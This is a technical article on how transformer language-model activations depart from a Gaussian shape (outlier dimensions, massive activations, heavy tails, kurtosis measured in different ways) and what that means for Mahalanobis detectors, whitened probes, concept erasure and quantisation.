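# Non-Gaussian activations in language models and the methods that assume Gaussian ones

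## What a Gaussian model of activations assumes

For each word or piece of a word in its input, a language model computes a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. It revises that vector layer by layer and uses the final version to predict what comes next. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Researchers use them to detect inputs unlike those the model has handled before, to read out properties that its text may not show, and to edit what it computes. Many of the tools for these tasks summarize the activations with a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

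The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, but not distributions in general. The activations of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, depart from the Gaussian shape in several measured ways. This doesn't always matter, because some methods that appear to assume a Gaussian use only the mean and covariance and would work on data of almost any shape. Others rely on the Gaussian's thin tails and give wrong results when the data doesn't have them.

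### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write one update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds one vector of $d$ numbers per token after layer $\ell$. The term $F_\ell$ covers the layer's two working parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Because a layer adds to the old vector and does not replace it, a large number that an early layer writes can persist through most of the stack. The running vector is the residual stream, and one entry of it is a coordinate, or dimension.

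*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses idealised layers that replace the activation vector with a dense mixture of its entries, instead of adding to it. Mixing many roughly independent numbers makes the result more Gaussian, as in the central limit theorem. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU and GELU, which cut off or damp negative inputs, make it less Gaussian, but only by a bounded amount. This argument doesn't apply to layers with residual addition, because the old vector passes through unmixed. A Gaussian is therefore a sensible first guess for some networks without residual addition, but it is less reliable for the transformers in actual use.

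Transformers also rescale their vectors. Layer normalisation, as Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, set it out, takes the mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ over the coordinates of a single token and outputs

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - m}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j,$$

with a learned gain $\gamma_j$ and shift $\beta_j$ for each coordinate and a tiny $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square, $\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$. BERT normalises at the end of each layer. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the stream on its way into attention and the MLP, and leaves the stream itself alone. Anyone who fits a Gaussian to GPT-2 therefore has to choose between vectors that keep their overall size and vectors that have lost it.

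Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, show that trained models concentrate large values in particular coordinates of the stream. In theory no single coordinate should matter, because every operation reads from the stream or writes to it through a full matrix, so rotating the stream and the matrices together would leave the model unchanged. They rule out layer normalisation as the cause, find strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect vanishes in models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

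### Mean, covariance, distance and whitening

Take one activation vector $x$ per token of some corpus. The mean $\mu = E[x]$ is the average vector, and the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = E[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^T],$$

with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The multivariate Gaussian with this mean and covariance has the density

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\, e^{-D^2(x)/2}, \qquad D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

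$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. Under a Gaussian, density depends only on $D$ and falls as $D$ grows.

A two-dimensional case shows what the inverse matrix does. Let the coordinates have standard deviations 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.6, so that

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.2\\ 1.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{2.56}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.2\\ -1.2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

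Token A deviates from the mean by (2, 1) and token B by (2, −1), so both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.24. The two coordinates are positively correlated, so A's deviation, with both coordinates above the mean, is more typical than B's, with one above and one below. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore only 1.25 for A but 5 for B. If the activations were Gaussian, 54% of tokens would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, and 8% would have a larger one than B.

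Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, $z = W(x-\mu)$, after which the data have zero mean, unit variances and no correlations. With $u = x-\mu$, one choice for the example is $z_1 = u_1/2$ and $z_2 = (u_2 - 0.3u_1)/0.8$. The second formula subtracts the part of $u_2$ that $u_1$ predicts, then divides by the standard deviation of the remainder. This maps A to (1, 0.5) and B to (1, −2). Their squared lengths are again 1.25 and 5, because Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after whitening.

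Infinitely many matrices $W$ satisfy the whitening condition $W^TW = \Sigma^{-1}$, and all of them are rotations of one another (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015, *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*). ZCA whitening ($W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$) keeps the new vector as close as possible to the old one, and PCA whitening sorts the new coordinates by how much of the original variation they carry. Distances are the same under every choice. Standardising is a weaker operation that divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and leaves the correlations in place. It would put A at (1, 1) and B at (1, −1), which are equally far from the origin, so the difference in their distances would be lost.

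### An anisotropic Gaussian is still Gaussian

Now multiply the first coordinate by 1,000. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\Sigma' = \begin{pmatrix} 4{,}000{,}000 & 1{,}200\\ 1{,}200 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

token B deviates by (2,000, −1), and its squared Mahalanobis distance is $(4{,}000{,}000 + 4{,}800{,}000 + 4{,}000{,}000)/2{,}560{,}000 = 5$, exactly as before. The general reason takes one line. For any invertible matrix $A$, the vector $Ax$ has mean $A\mu$ and covariance $A\Sigma A^T$, and

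$$(Ax-A\mu)^T(A\Sigma A^T)^{-1}(Ax-A\mu) = (x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

A vector is Gaussian when every weighted sum of its coordinates follows a bell curve. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 only changes the weights in those sums, so the vector stays Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution can therefore be extremely elongated, with one coordinate far larger than the rest, so enormous coordinates are not evidence against a Gaussian model.

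The cancellation also holds for estimated parameters, since the mean and covariance of a sample transform in the same way as the true ones. But it requires inverting the covariance unmodified, which often isn't done in practice. With fewer tokens than coordinates, the sample covariance has no inverse, and with only somewhat more, its smallest variances are badly off. The usual fix is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix, commonly the identity times the average variance. In the original units, a 1% blend barely changes the scores in the example, giving 1.25 for A and 4.86 for B. After the rescaling, the average variance is about two million, so the same blend adds 20,000 to the second coordinate's true variance of 1. That coordinate then contributes almost nothing to the score, and both tokens score 1.005.

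Keeping only the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, has a similar effect. With one component of the rescaled data, A and B both score 1. Dropping components is risky even without an oversized coordinate. In the original units, the top component alone gives A 1.11 and B 0.55, which ranks them in the wrong order. Limited numerical precision is another risk, because a 32-bit eigenvalue routine makes errors of about a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue. Here that is a few tenths, and the smaller eigenvalue is only 0.64.

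### Kurtosis, heavy tails and other names for odd activations

Kurtosis is the standard one-number test of tail weight:

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{E[(x-m)^4]}{\left(E[(x-m)^2]\right)^2}.$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its mean and variance, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian of equal variance, and its kurtosis is usually above 3.

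The kurtosis formula doesn't specify what to average over, which has caused confusion. Averaging over tokens at a fixed coordinate tests the distribution that a Gaussian detector fits. Elhage and colleagues and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) instead average over the coordinates of a single token. The two methods can give very different values. Suppose that 767 coordinates are standard Gaussians and one more is a Gaussian with mean 1,000 and variance 1. Every coordinate then has a kurtosis of 3 across tokens, but the kurtosis across a single token's coordinates is about 765. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to their model's residual stream, the across-coordinate kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3, because a rotation spreads one large entry over all the coordinates. Across-coordinate kurtosis is therefore a good test of whether the model favours particular coordinates,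 which is what they wanted to know, but it doesn't reliably show whether the cloud of tokens is Gaussian.

Anisotropy means unequal use of directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, follow earlier work in measuring it as the average cosine similarity of random token pairs (the cosine of the angle between their vectors). They separate two causes that this average does not distinguish, both compatible with a perfect Gaussian. The first is a coordinate with a large but steady value, which pushes every cosine towards 1 without affecting which pairs come out as more similar. The second is a coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance, which determines which pairs look alike without changing the average.

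An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance far exceeds the others' across most tokens. Researchers identify these dimensions by different criteria. Kovaleva and colleagues used the normalisation weights, selecting coordinates whose gain and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. Tim Dettmers and co-workers instead used the activations, requiring a magnitude above 6 in more than a quarter of layers and 6% of tokens.

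A massive activation is a single value, at one coordinate of one token. Sun and colleagues set a loose threshold, a magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates it as a test on the largest value in the hidden state. These values occur at a few fixed coordinates and a few special tokens, often the first one in the text, and they hardly change with the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds the same constancy in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token to explain it. Sun and colleagues found no overlap between massive activations and outlier dimensions. By Dettmers's criterion, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them contains a massive activation. Unlike an outlier dimension, a massive activation cannot be part of a single Gaussian distribution.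 A coordinate that equals a huge constant at one token in 1,000 and stays near zero elsewhere has a kurtosis across tokens of about 998.

The last example is the scale mixture, the simplest model of heavy tails in many dimensions. A sample is $x = \mu + s\,g$, where $g$ is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and $s$ is an independent random positive number. If $s$ is 1 for 99% of tokens and 10 for the rest, each coordinate has a kurtosis of about 76. The contours of equal density are still ellipsoids. Normalisation can undo the mixture when $\mu$ is zero, because dividing a vector by its own root mean square cancels $s$.

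### Four assumptions in one

"Assume the activations are Gaussian" bundles together four claims that can fail separately.

The mildest assumption is that second moments exist and that the sample is large enough to estimate them. The number of values to estimate grows roughly with the square of the width, and a covariance matrix over 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted one Gaussian to each layer of three models of that width and used it to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Accuracy levelled off at 1,000 training sentences, or about 15,000 tokens, so that was enough data for the task. Extreme values make the estimates less stable. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) fitted detectors to the internal features of game-playing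 agents, using either the ordinary covariance or a robust one computed from the most tightly packed subset of points. On moderately noisy frames of the game Breakout, the robust detector was right 88.5% of the time and the ordinary one 63.3%, although both were fitted to clean data. On clean Gaussian data the two estimates should roughly agree up to a constant factor, so the gap hints that the features are not Gaussian.

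A Gaussian model also assumes that the activations form one population. If they form several clusters, the mean can lie between them, and a point there gets a distance of zero even though it resembles none of the data. Clusters of unequal size cause a different error. Li and colleagues found that rare and frequent tokens occupy separate regions, and that in the lower layers their Gaussian mainly fit the frequent tokens and gave high anomaly scores to rare but legitimate words. Fitting several Gaussians still helped little, as accuracy was 83.0% with one, 84.9% with a mixture of eight and 82.7% with a mixture of sixteen. Dropping the off-diagonal covariances, by contrast, lowered accuracy by more than seven percentage points. Li and colleagues defend the single Gaussian as the distribution that adds the least structure to a given mean and covariance. That is a fair reason to use it by default,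 but it is not evidence that the data are Gaussian, and they acknowledge earlier work that found non-Gaussian embeddings.

A Gaussian model also determines how often extreme activations occur. If the data are Gaussian, the whitened coordinates are independent standard normals, so $D^2$, the sum of their squares, follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, mean $d$ and variance $2d$. This distribution gives a threshold for any chosen tail probability. With 768 coordinates, for example, only 1% of Gaussian tokens exceed $D^2 = 862$. The mean of $D^2$ is $d$ for any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, but without the Gaussian assumption the best general guarantee is Markov's inequality, which puts the 1% threshold at 76,800. Zhang and colleagues give a proof of the chi-square law for their detector and use it to set the threshold. Their final step is not justified,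 because they score each state by its distance to the nearest of several class means, and the smallest of several distances does not in general follow the distribution that each one follows alone.

In high dimensions, the chi-square threshold is sensitive to small departures from a Gaussian. In a 768-dimensional scale mixture where $s^2$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3.12, close to the Gaussian value of 3. But the standard deviation of $D^2$ rises from 39 to about 159, and if $s^2$ is roughly bell-shaped, more than a quarter of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold meant to flag 1%. Ranking tokens by $D$ still orders them by density, because density in a scale mixture falls as $D$ grows.

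The assumption people most often make without noticing is that uncorrelated variables are independent. Whitening removes correlations, which makes jointly Gaussian variables independent but can leave other variables dependent. In the mixture where 1% of tokens have ten times the usual scale, two whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, yet they take extreme values together because they share $s$. Before whitening, with unit-variance Gaussians, both coordinates exceed 10 in magnitude a hundred times more often than they would if they were independent. Whitening only divides each coordinate by a constant, so the same ratio holds at the rescaled threshold.

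### What each method needs

Five families of methods rely on these assumptions to different degrees. The middle column below shows what each method needs for basic use, and the right column shows what a stronger claim requires.

| Method | Basic use | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis outlier detection: score an input by its distance from familiar ones | An estimable covariance; one population, or a separate mean for each known class | Gaussian tails, for a chi-square threshold |
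| Backdoor and mechanistic anomaly detection: flag inputs that a model processes differently from trusted ones | The same, with trusted data from every normal cluster | Gaussian tails, for a false-alarm rate fixed in advance |
| Whitened linear probe: a linear classifier that reads a property from whitened activations | An estimable covariance | One Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, for the claim that no classifier could do better |
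| Linear concept erasure: edit activations so that linear classifiers cannot predict a property | Finite second moments | Uncorrelated means independent, for the claim that no classifier of any kind can recover it |
| Rare-output estimation: extrapolate from fitted activations to events absent from the sample | Estimable moments and a correct shape far outside the data | Gaussian tails if the fit is Gaussian; independence if it treats whitened directions separately |

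Detection papers mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal example (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even when its chi-square threshold is badly wrong. In rare-output estimation, the result is itself a tail probability, so errors in the modeled tail affect it directly.

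### Why researchers test on Gaussian data

A researcher who draws artificial data from a Gaussian with a chosen $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can calculate the correct results in advance. In the two-dimensional example, the share of points with $D^2$ above 5 is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8.2%. If two equally common classes share that covariance and their means differ by (2, −1), the best possible classifier weights the coordinates by $\Sigma^{-1}(2,-1)^T = (1.25, -2.5)$ and misclassifies 13.2% of cases. A probe with a higher error rate has not learned the right direction or cutoff, and one with a reliably lower error rate on fresh data has a bug. Any weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws. Ordinary sampling would need billions of draws to confirm that figure, but the formula gives it directly, so researchers can use it to test an estimator of rare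 events.

All four assumptions hold in such data by construction, so a failure there points to an error in the algebra or code, or to too small a sample. For a trained model's activations, the true density is unknown, and the same failure could also come from clusters, non-Gaussian tails, hidden dependence, or a covariance estimate distorted by a few unusual tokens.

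## Heavy tails in the residual streams of GPT-2, Pythia and newer models

Published values of activation kurtosis range from almost exactly 3, the Gaussian value, to more than 70,000. They vary partly because models differ and partly because some researchers average over the coordinates of one token, others over the tokens at one coordinate, and others over all tokens and coordinates together.

### Testing the causes of large coordinates

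Elhage and colleagues ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in magnitude. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, and the count grew with depth. To avoid relying on a threshold, they then measured the kurtosis across each token's coordinates and averaged it over many tokens.

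They expected a kurtosis of 3, the Gaussian value, on the assumption that the model represents each feature of the text by a random direction in the stream. The entries of a random direction in high dimensions look like independent draws from a Gaussian, up to a common factor. A token's vector would then be a weighted sum of such directions, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far above 3 until they applied a random rotation, so they looked for what makes the coordinate axes different from random directions.

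Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the heavy tails, because it gives each coordinate its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so it works the same way in any orthonormal basis. The model performed as well as before, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding error was another possible explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses accuracy, and a model might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model's residual stream and its matrices together should damage the model. When Elhage and colleagues did this, the test loss, about 3.02, changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

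Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both reached nearly the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared along the axes the layers computed in. In the model with many rotations, only slight tails remained. The large coordinates thus seem to develop when many layers work along the same axes, and the model does not need them to reach a good loss.

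The remaining candidate was Adam, which divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. This makes its steps depend on the choice of axes. A simplified version of Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1). Taking the signs in axes rotated by 45 degrees and then rotating back gives a step along (1, 0) instead. Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam is responsible, but the later finding that the effect vanishes under plain stochastic gradient descent supports that explanation.

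*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* supports the same explanation with a calculation. It takes a weight matrix that preserves the lengths of vectors and bounds how far one training step can move it from that state. With step size $\eta$ and width $d$, the bound is of order $\eta$ for an update that treats the matrix as a whole, and of order $\eta\sqrt d + \eta^2 d$ for one that takes the sign of each entry. A matrix that no longer preserves lengths can enlarge some directions more than others. These are upper bounds for simplified algorithms, so they make the explanation plausible but don't show that Adam behaves this way.

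Direct comparisons of training algorithms give less clear results. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. Models trained with Muon had lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on a fifth, although the two sets of models had nearly identical weight distributions. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training is based on the theory that Adam's rescaling of individual coordinates steadily builds up extreme activations. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) argues that this process cannot explain why one model became hard to compress to 4 bits, because the kurtosis of the model's weights was falling at the time. This argument is weaker than the paper suggests, because the theory is about activations, not weights, and the reported correlation of −0.26, over at most 16 checkpoints, is too small to distinguish from zero.

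### From "nearly Gaussian" to logistic

A January 2023 description of GPT-2 called its residual stream nearly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) revised this a month later, placing GPT-2's activations between the Gaussian and the logistic distribution. The logistic is bell-shaped too, but its tails fall off like $e^{-x}$ instead of the Gaussian's $e^{-x^2}$, and its kurtosis is 4.2. A value more than five standard deviations from the mean is about 400 times as likely under a logistic as under a Gaussian.

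Conjecture, an AI safety company, also tracked how the residual stream's distribution changed during training, using Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training. In models of 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the distribution began roughly Gaussian and became logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps. The largest values grew quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. These values were small in the first two blocks, reached full size by the third or fourth, and shrank again in the last few. They were also more extreme than a heavy-tailed curve would produce, so the stream seems to combine a logistic bulk with a separate set of outliers.

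Conjecture suspected that an interaction between Adam and layer normalisation causes the outliers. The experiments by Elhage and colleagues don't exclude this, because their modified models still rescaled every vector. Conjecture also suggested that the outliers might serve some function, since the model removes them so precisely before its output. The rotated models are some evidence against this, because they reached the same loss without large coordinates in the stream. The outliers could still serve a function that depends on a direction rather than a particular coordinate.

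Later work compared more curves on three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, using short artificial sentences on ten subjects and in twelve styles or languages. In Pythia, the logistic or a close relative fitted best 85% of the time. In GPT-2, Student's t-distribution with few degrees of freedom fitted best 37% of the time. The tails of a t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom fall only as a power of $x$. Its variance is infinite when $\nu$ is 2 or less, and its kurtosis is infinite when $\nu$ is between 2 and 4. If individual coordinates followed such a curve with $\nu = 3$, their covariance matrix would exist, but estimates of it would converge very slowly as the sample grew.

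### What pooling does to a histogram

There is a problem with reading the fits this way. They put all the coordinates of a layer into one histogram, whereas a Gaussian detector gives each coordinate its own mean and variance. Suppose that coordinate $j$ is exactly Gaussian across tokens, with mean zero and variance $v_j$. The kurtosis of the pooled values is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}_{\text{pooled}} = 3\,\frac{\frac1d\sum_j v_j^2}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j v_j\right)^2},$$

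which equals 3 only if all the variances are equal. If half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 2, the average of $v_j$ is 2.5, the average of $v_j^2$ is 8.5 and the pooled kurtosis is 4.08. That is already close to the logistic's 4.2.

Pooled Gaussians can reproduce a logistic distribution exactly if their variances have the right spread, and a t-distribution exactly if their inverse variances follow a gamma distribution. A good logistic or t fit to pooled data therefore doesn't show that any individual coordinate has heavy tails. The coordinates could still be jointly Gaussian, in which case the chi-square threshold would be correct. The fits also showed small side peaks, which pooling could explain too, because a coordinate with a large, steady mean adds a small peak.

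Standardising each coordinate across tokens before pooling is a simple way to remove the effect of unequal variances. Gaussian coordinates then give a pooled kurtosis of 3, and any excess comes from the distributions of individual coordinates across tokens. This would test the coordinates but not directions that combine them, which require full whitening.

Even without standardising, a very large pooled kurtosis can show that the coordinates are not all Gaussian. The pooled kurtosis of $d$ Gaussian coordinates cannot exceed $3d$, even if their means differ. It approaches this limit when one coordinate has nearly all the variance. At a width of 768, the limit is 2,304.

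This limit separates two of the models in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, both of width 768 with ordinary residual connections. In the one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, excess kurtosis after 50,000 steps was 73,998 at layer 8, 40,527 at layer 16 and 553 at layer 22. The values at layers 8 and 16 are far too high for any set of 768 Gaussian coordinates, so at least some coordinates must be non-Gaussian across tokens. These two values cannot come from computing kurtosis within each token, because 768 numbers cannot have a kurtosis above about 766. The other model, trained with a different algorithm and starting weights, had an average excess kurtosis of about 115. A single Gaussian coordinate with 22% of the total variance could produce that figure.

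Excess kurtosis also varies with depth, so a figure for a model means little without the layer. The same paper measured it after the normalisation before attention in three public Qwen3-style models with 0.6 billion parameters each. With standard residual connections, it fell from 192 at layer 3 to 2.3 at layer 26. In a variant that learns how to combine the outputs of earlier layers, it was 1.3 at layer 3, 130 at layer 12 and 50 at layer 26. The models also differed in the length of their training sequences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the connections.

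*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis for each channel (coordinate). Models with linear attention, which omits the softmax step that turns attention scores into weights, had a mean kurtosis two to three times lower than transformers such as Qwen2.5. Softmax is a plausible source of extreme values. When attention puts all its weight on one of $n$ tokens, one weight is 1 and the other $n-1$ are 0. For $n = 512$, these weights have an excess kurtosis of 507.

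### Normality tests on LLaMA-3-8B

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B. The test measures the greatest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a Gaussian, then calculates how often sampling noise alone would produce a gap that large. Singh reports that 27 of the model's 32 layers failed at the 5% level, but also lists six that passed: 1, 7, 20, 26, 28 and 30. These add up to 33 layers, so at least one of the two counts is wrong.

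The discrepancy is small, and either count would leave most layers non-Gaussian by this test. A more serious problem is that Singh doesn't report how many values each test used or how they were pooled. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a Gaussian and a logistic with the same variance is about 0.023. With 1,000 independent values, the test rejects only when the gap exceeds 0.043, so a logistic layer would usually pass. With 100,000 values, the cutoff is 0.0043, and the same layer would almost certainly fail. The split between passing and failing layers may therefore depend as much on the sample as on the model. Pooling could also make a layer fail even when each of its coordinates is Gaussian.

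Singh also derives a limit on the damage from quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The derivation assumes Gaussian activations and predicts that 3-bit weights should raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of at most 1.06. The actual factor was 1.36. Singh attributes the failure to non-Gaussian layers, but elsewhere in the paper incorrectly calls the same bound conservative, when it underestimates the damage. The derivation relies on other simplifications too, so the mismatch is weak evidence that the activations are non-Gaussian.

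### Why random directions look Gaussian

Instead of examining coordinates, one could project the activations onto random directions and check whether each projection is Gaussian. Such projections usually look better than the coordinates do. Take $d$ independent coordinates with mean zero, variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis $\gamma$, and form a weighted sum with weights $a_i$ whose squares add up to 1. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* derives the excess kurtosis of the sum as

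$$\gamma_{\text{sum}} = \gamma \sum_{i=1}^d a_i^4.$$

For a single coordinate, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the excess kurtosis is unchanged. For a random direction, the sum of the fourth powers of the weights is on average $3/(d+2)$. At a width of 768, an excess kurtosis of 100 in every coordinate therefore shrinks to about 0.4, an instance of the central limit theorem. A direction with equal weights on only ten coordinates would still have an excess kurtosis of 10.

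Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984) that most projections of a high-dimensional cloud of points are close to the same Gaussian, even if the coordinates are dependent, as long as most points have about the same length and most pairs are nearly perpendicular. The corners of a 768-dimensional cube centered at the origin meet both conditions. Each coordinate is either −1 or 1, which is far from Gaussian, yet a typical random projection has an excess kurtosis of about −0.008.

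This makes random projections a poor test for the directions that matter for monitoring. For example, if activations are standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, except for a feature that shifts 1% of tokens by 10 along one direction, the excess kurtosis is 23.5 along that direction but averages about 0.0005 along a random one. The standard error of a kurtosis estimate from $n$ tokens is about $\sqrt{24/n}$, so even with 100 million tokens the error would be about as large as the effect. An analyst who checked a hundred random directions would conclude that the data were Gaussian and miss a shift ten times the standard deviation of the background noise.

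Activations that look Gaussian along a random direction may not look Gaussian along one found by training a probe or searching for a feature, because researchers choose those directions because the data along them are unusual. Elhage and colleagues also expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most tokens, which gives them heavy tails.

Random projections can still reveal one kind of departure from a Gaussian, a scale that varies from token to token. In the scale mixture from the previous section, where 1% of tokens have ten times the usual scale, every projection has a kurtosis of about 76. The points in this mixture have very different lengths, which violates the first condition of Diaconis and Freedman. Failing a projection test is therefore good evidence that the activations are not Gaussian, but a pass mainly shows that their lengths are fairly uniform and that no feature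 dominates the cloud.

### Removing residual connections

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* uses the same formula to calculate how much closer to Gaussian a layer without residual addition makes its activations. Applying GELU to a Gaussian input produces an excess kurtosis of about 3.1, but a dense mixture of 768 such entries reduces this to about 0.004. Each layer therefore removes most of the non-Gaussianity that its nonlinearity creates, as long as the weights stay spread out and the entries stay roughly independent during training.

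For layers with residual addition, the paper assumes independent coordinates with unit variance and random Gaussian weights. In a wide network, its formula for the excess kurtosis after one addition then simplifies to

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{\gamma_{\text{old}}}{(1+m_2)^2},$$

where $m_2$ is the variance of what the layer adds. For GELU, $m_2$ is about 0.43, so the excess falls by half instead of by a factor of 768. The paper describes residual addition as preserving non-Gaussianity and sometimes amplifying it, but this formula only permits shrinkage. If 48 successive layers each added that much variance, an initial excess of 100 would fall to about 0.2. Growth during training must therefore come from what the layers learn to add, which the calculation leaves out by assuming random weights.

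The experiments used LLaMA-style models with 24 layers, a width of 768 and 194 million parameters, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The main alternative to AdamW was KL Shampoo, which rescales the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. Some models also had orthogonal starting weights, which preserve the lengths of vectors, and a schedule that controls how sharply attention concentrates at each depth. The table shows the excess kurtosis averaged over all layers.

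| Residual addition | Training algorithm | Starting weights | Attention schedule | After 12,000 steps | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | AdamW | Default | No | 3,204 | 23,142 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Default | No | 56 | 186 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | No | 39 | 114 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 40 | 115 |
| No | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 0.02 | 0.01 |

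The last two models differ only in their residual connections, so they provide the cleanest comparison. The choice of optimizer also matters greatly. In the top two rows, replacing AdamW while keeping the residual connections lowered the final value by a factor of more than 100. Each configuration was trained only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to the random seed.

Removing the residual connections lowered accuracy and slowed training. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, the best residual-free model, trained with KL Shampoo, averaged 43.5%, against 45.2% for a residual model trained with KL Shampoo and 44.9% for one trained with AdamW. At 730 million parameters, the gap between the two KL Shampoo models grew from 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Training ran at 1.7 steps per second, against 4.8 for the residual model with AdamW. AdamW hardly worked without residual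 connections, and its training loss was still 6.48 after 20,000 steps, compared with about 2.67 for the full recipe.

The benefit appears after weights and activations are quantised to 8 bits. The smaller residual-free model kept an accuracy of 42.9%, while the residual models fell to 40.2% with KL Shampoo and 36.9% with AdamW. Kurtosis only roughly predicts this loss in accuracy. The two residual models with orthogonal starting weights have almost the same kurtosis, 114 and 115, but the first lost 1.2 percentage points and the second lost 3.1.

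### Lighter tails with residual connections in place

Other designs reduce the outliers while keeping residual addition. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared two 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens. One used the standard block, which normalises the input of each sublayer, and the other used a redesigned block without these normalisation layers. Average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model but peaked below 10 in the redesigned one, with matching loss. In a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the redesigned model, kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than in the standard design over about 90 billion tokens of training. A model can therefore have residual connections and predict well without heavy tails on the usual scale.

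*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) trained a modified architecture called FOG-max on 420 billion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a standard Llama model. In a training run that failed, kurtosis became abnormal long before the loss did. *$\mu$nit Scaling* (2025) reports that models of 1 to 13 billion parameters trained with its method lack the outliers that standard models have at the inputs of their attention and feed-forward blocks, but it does not identify what causes those outliers.

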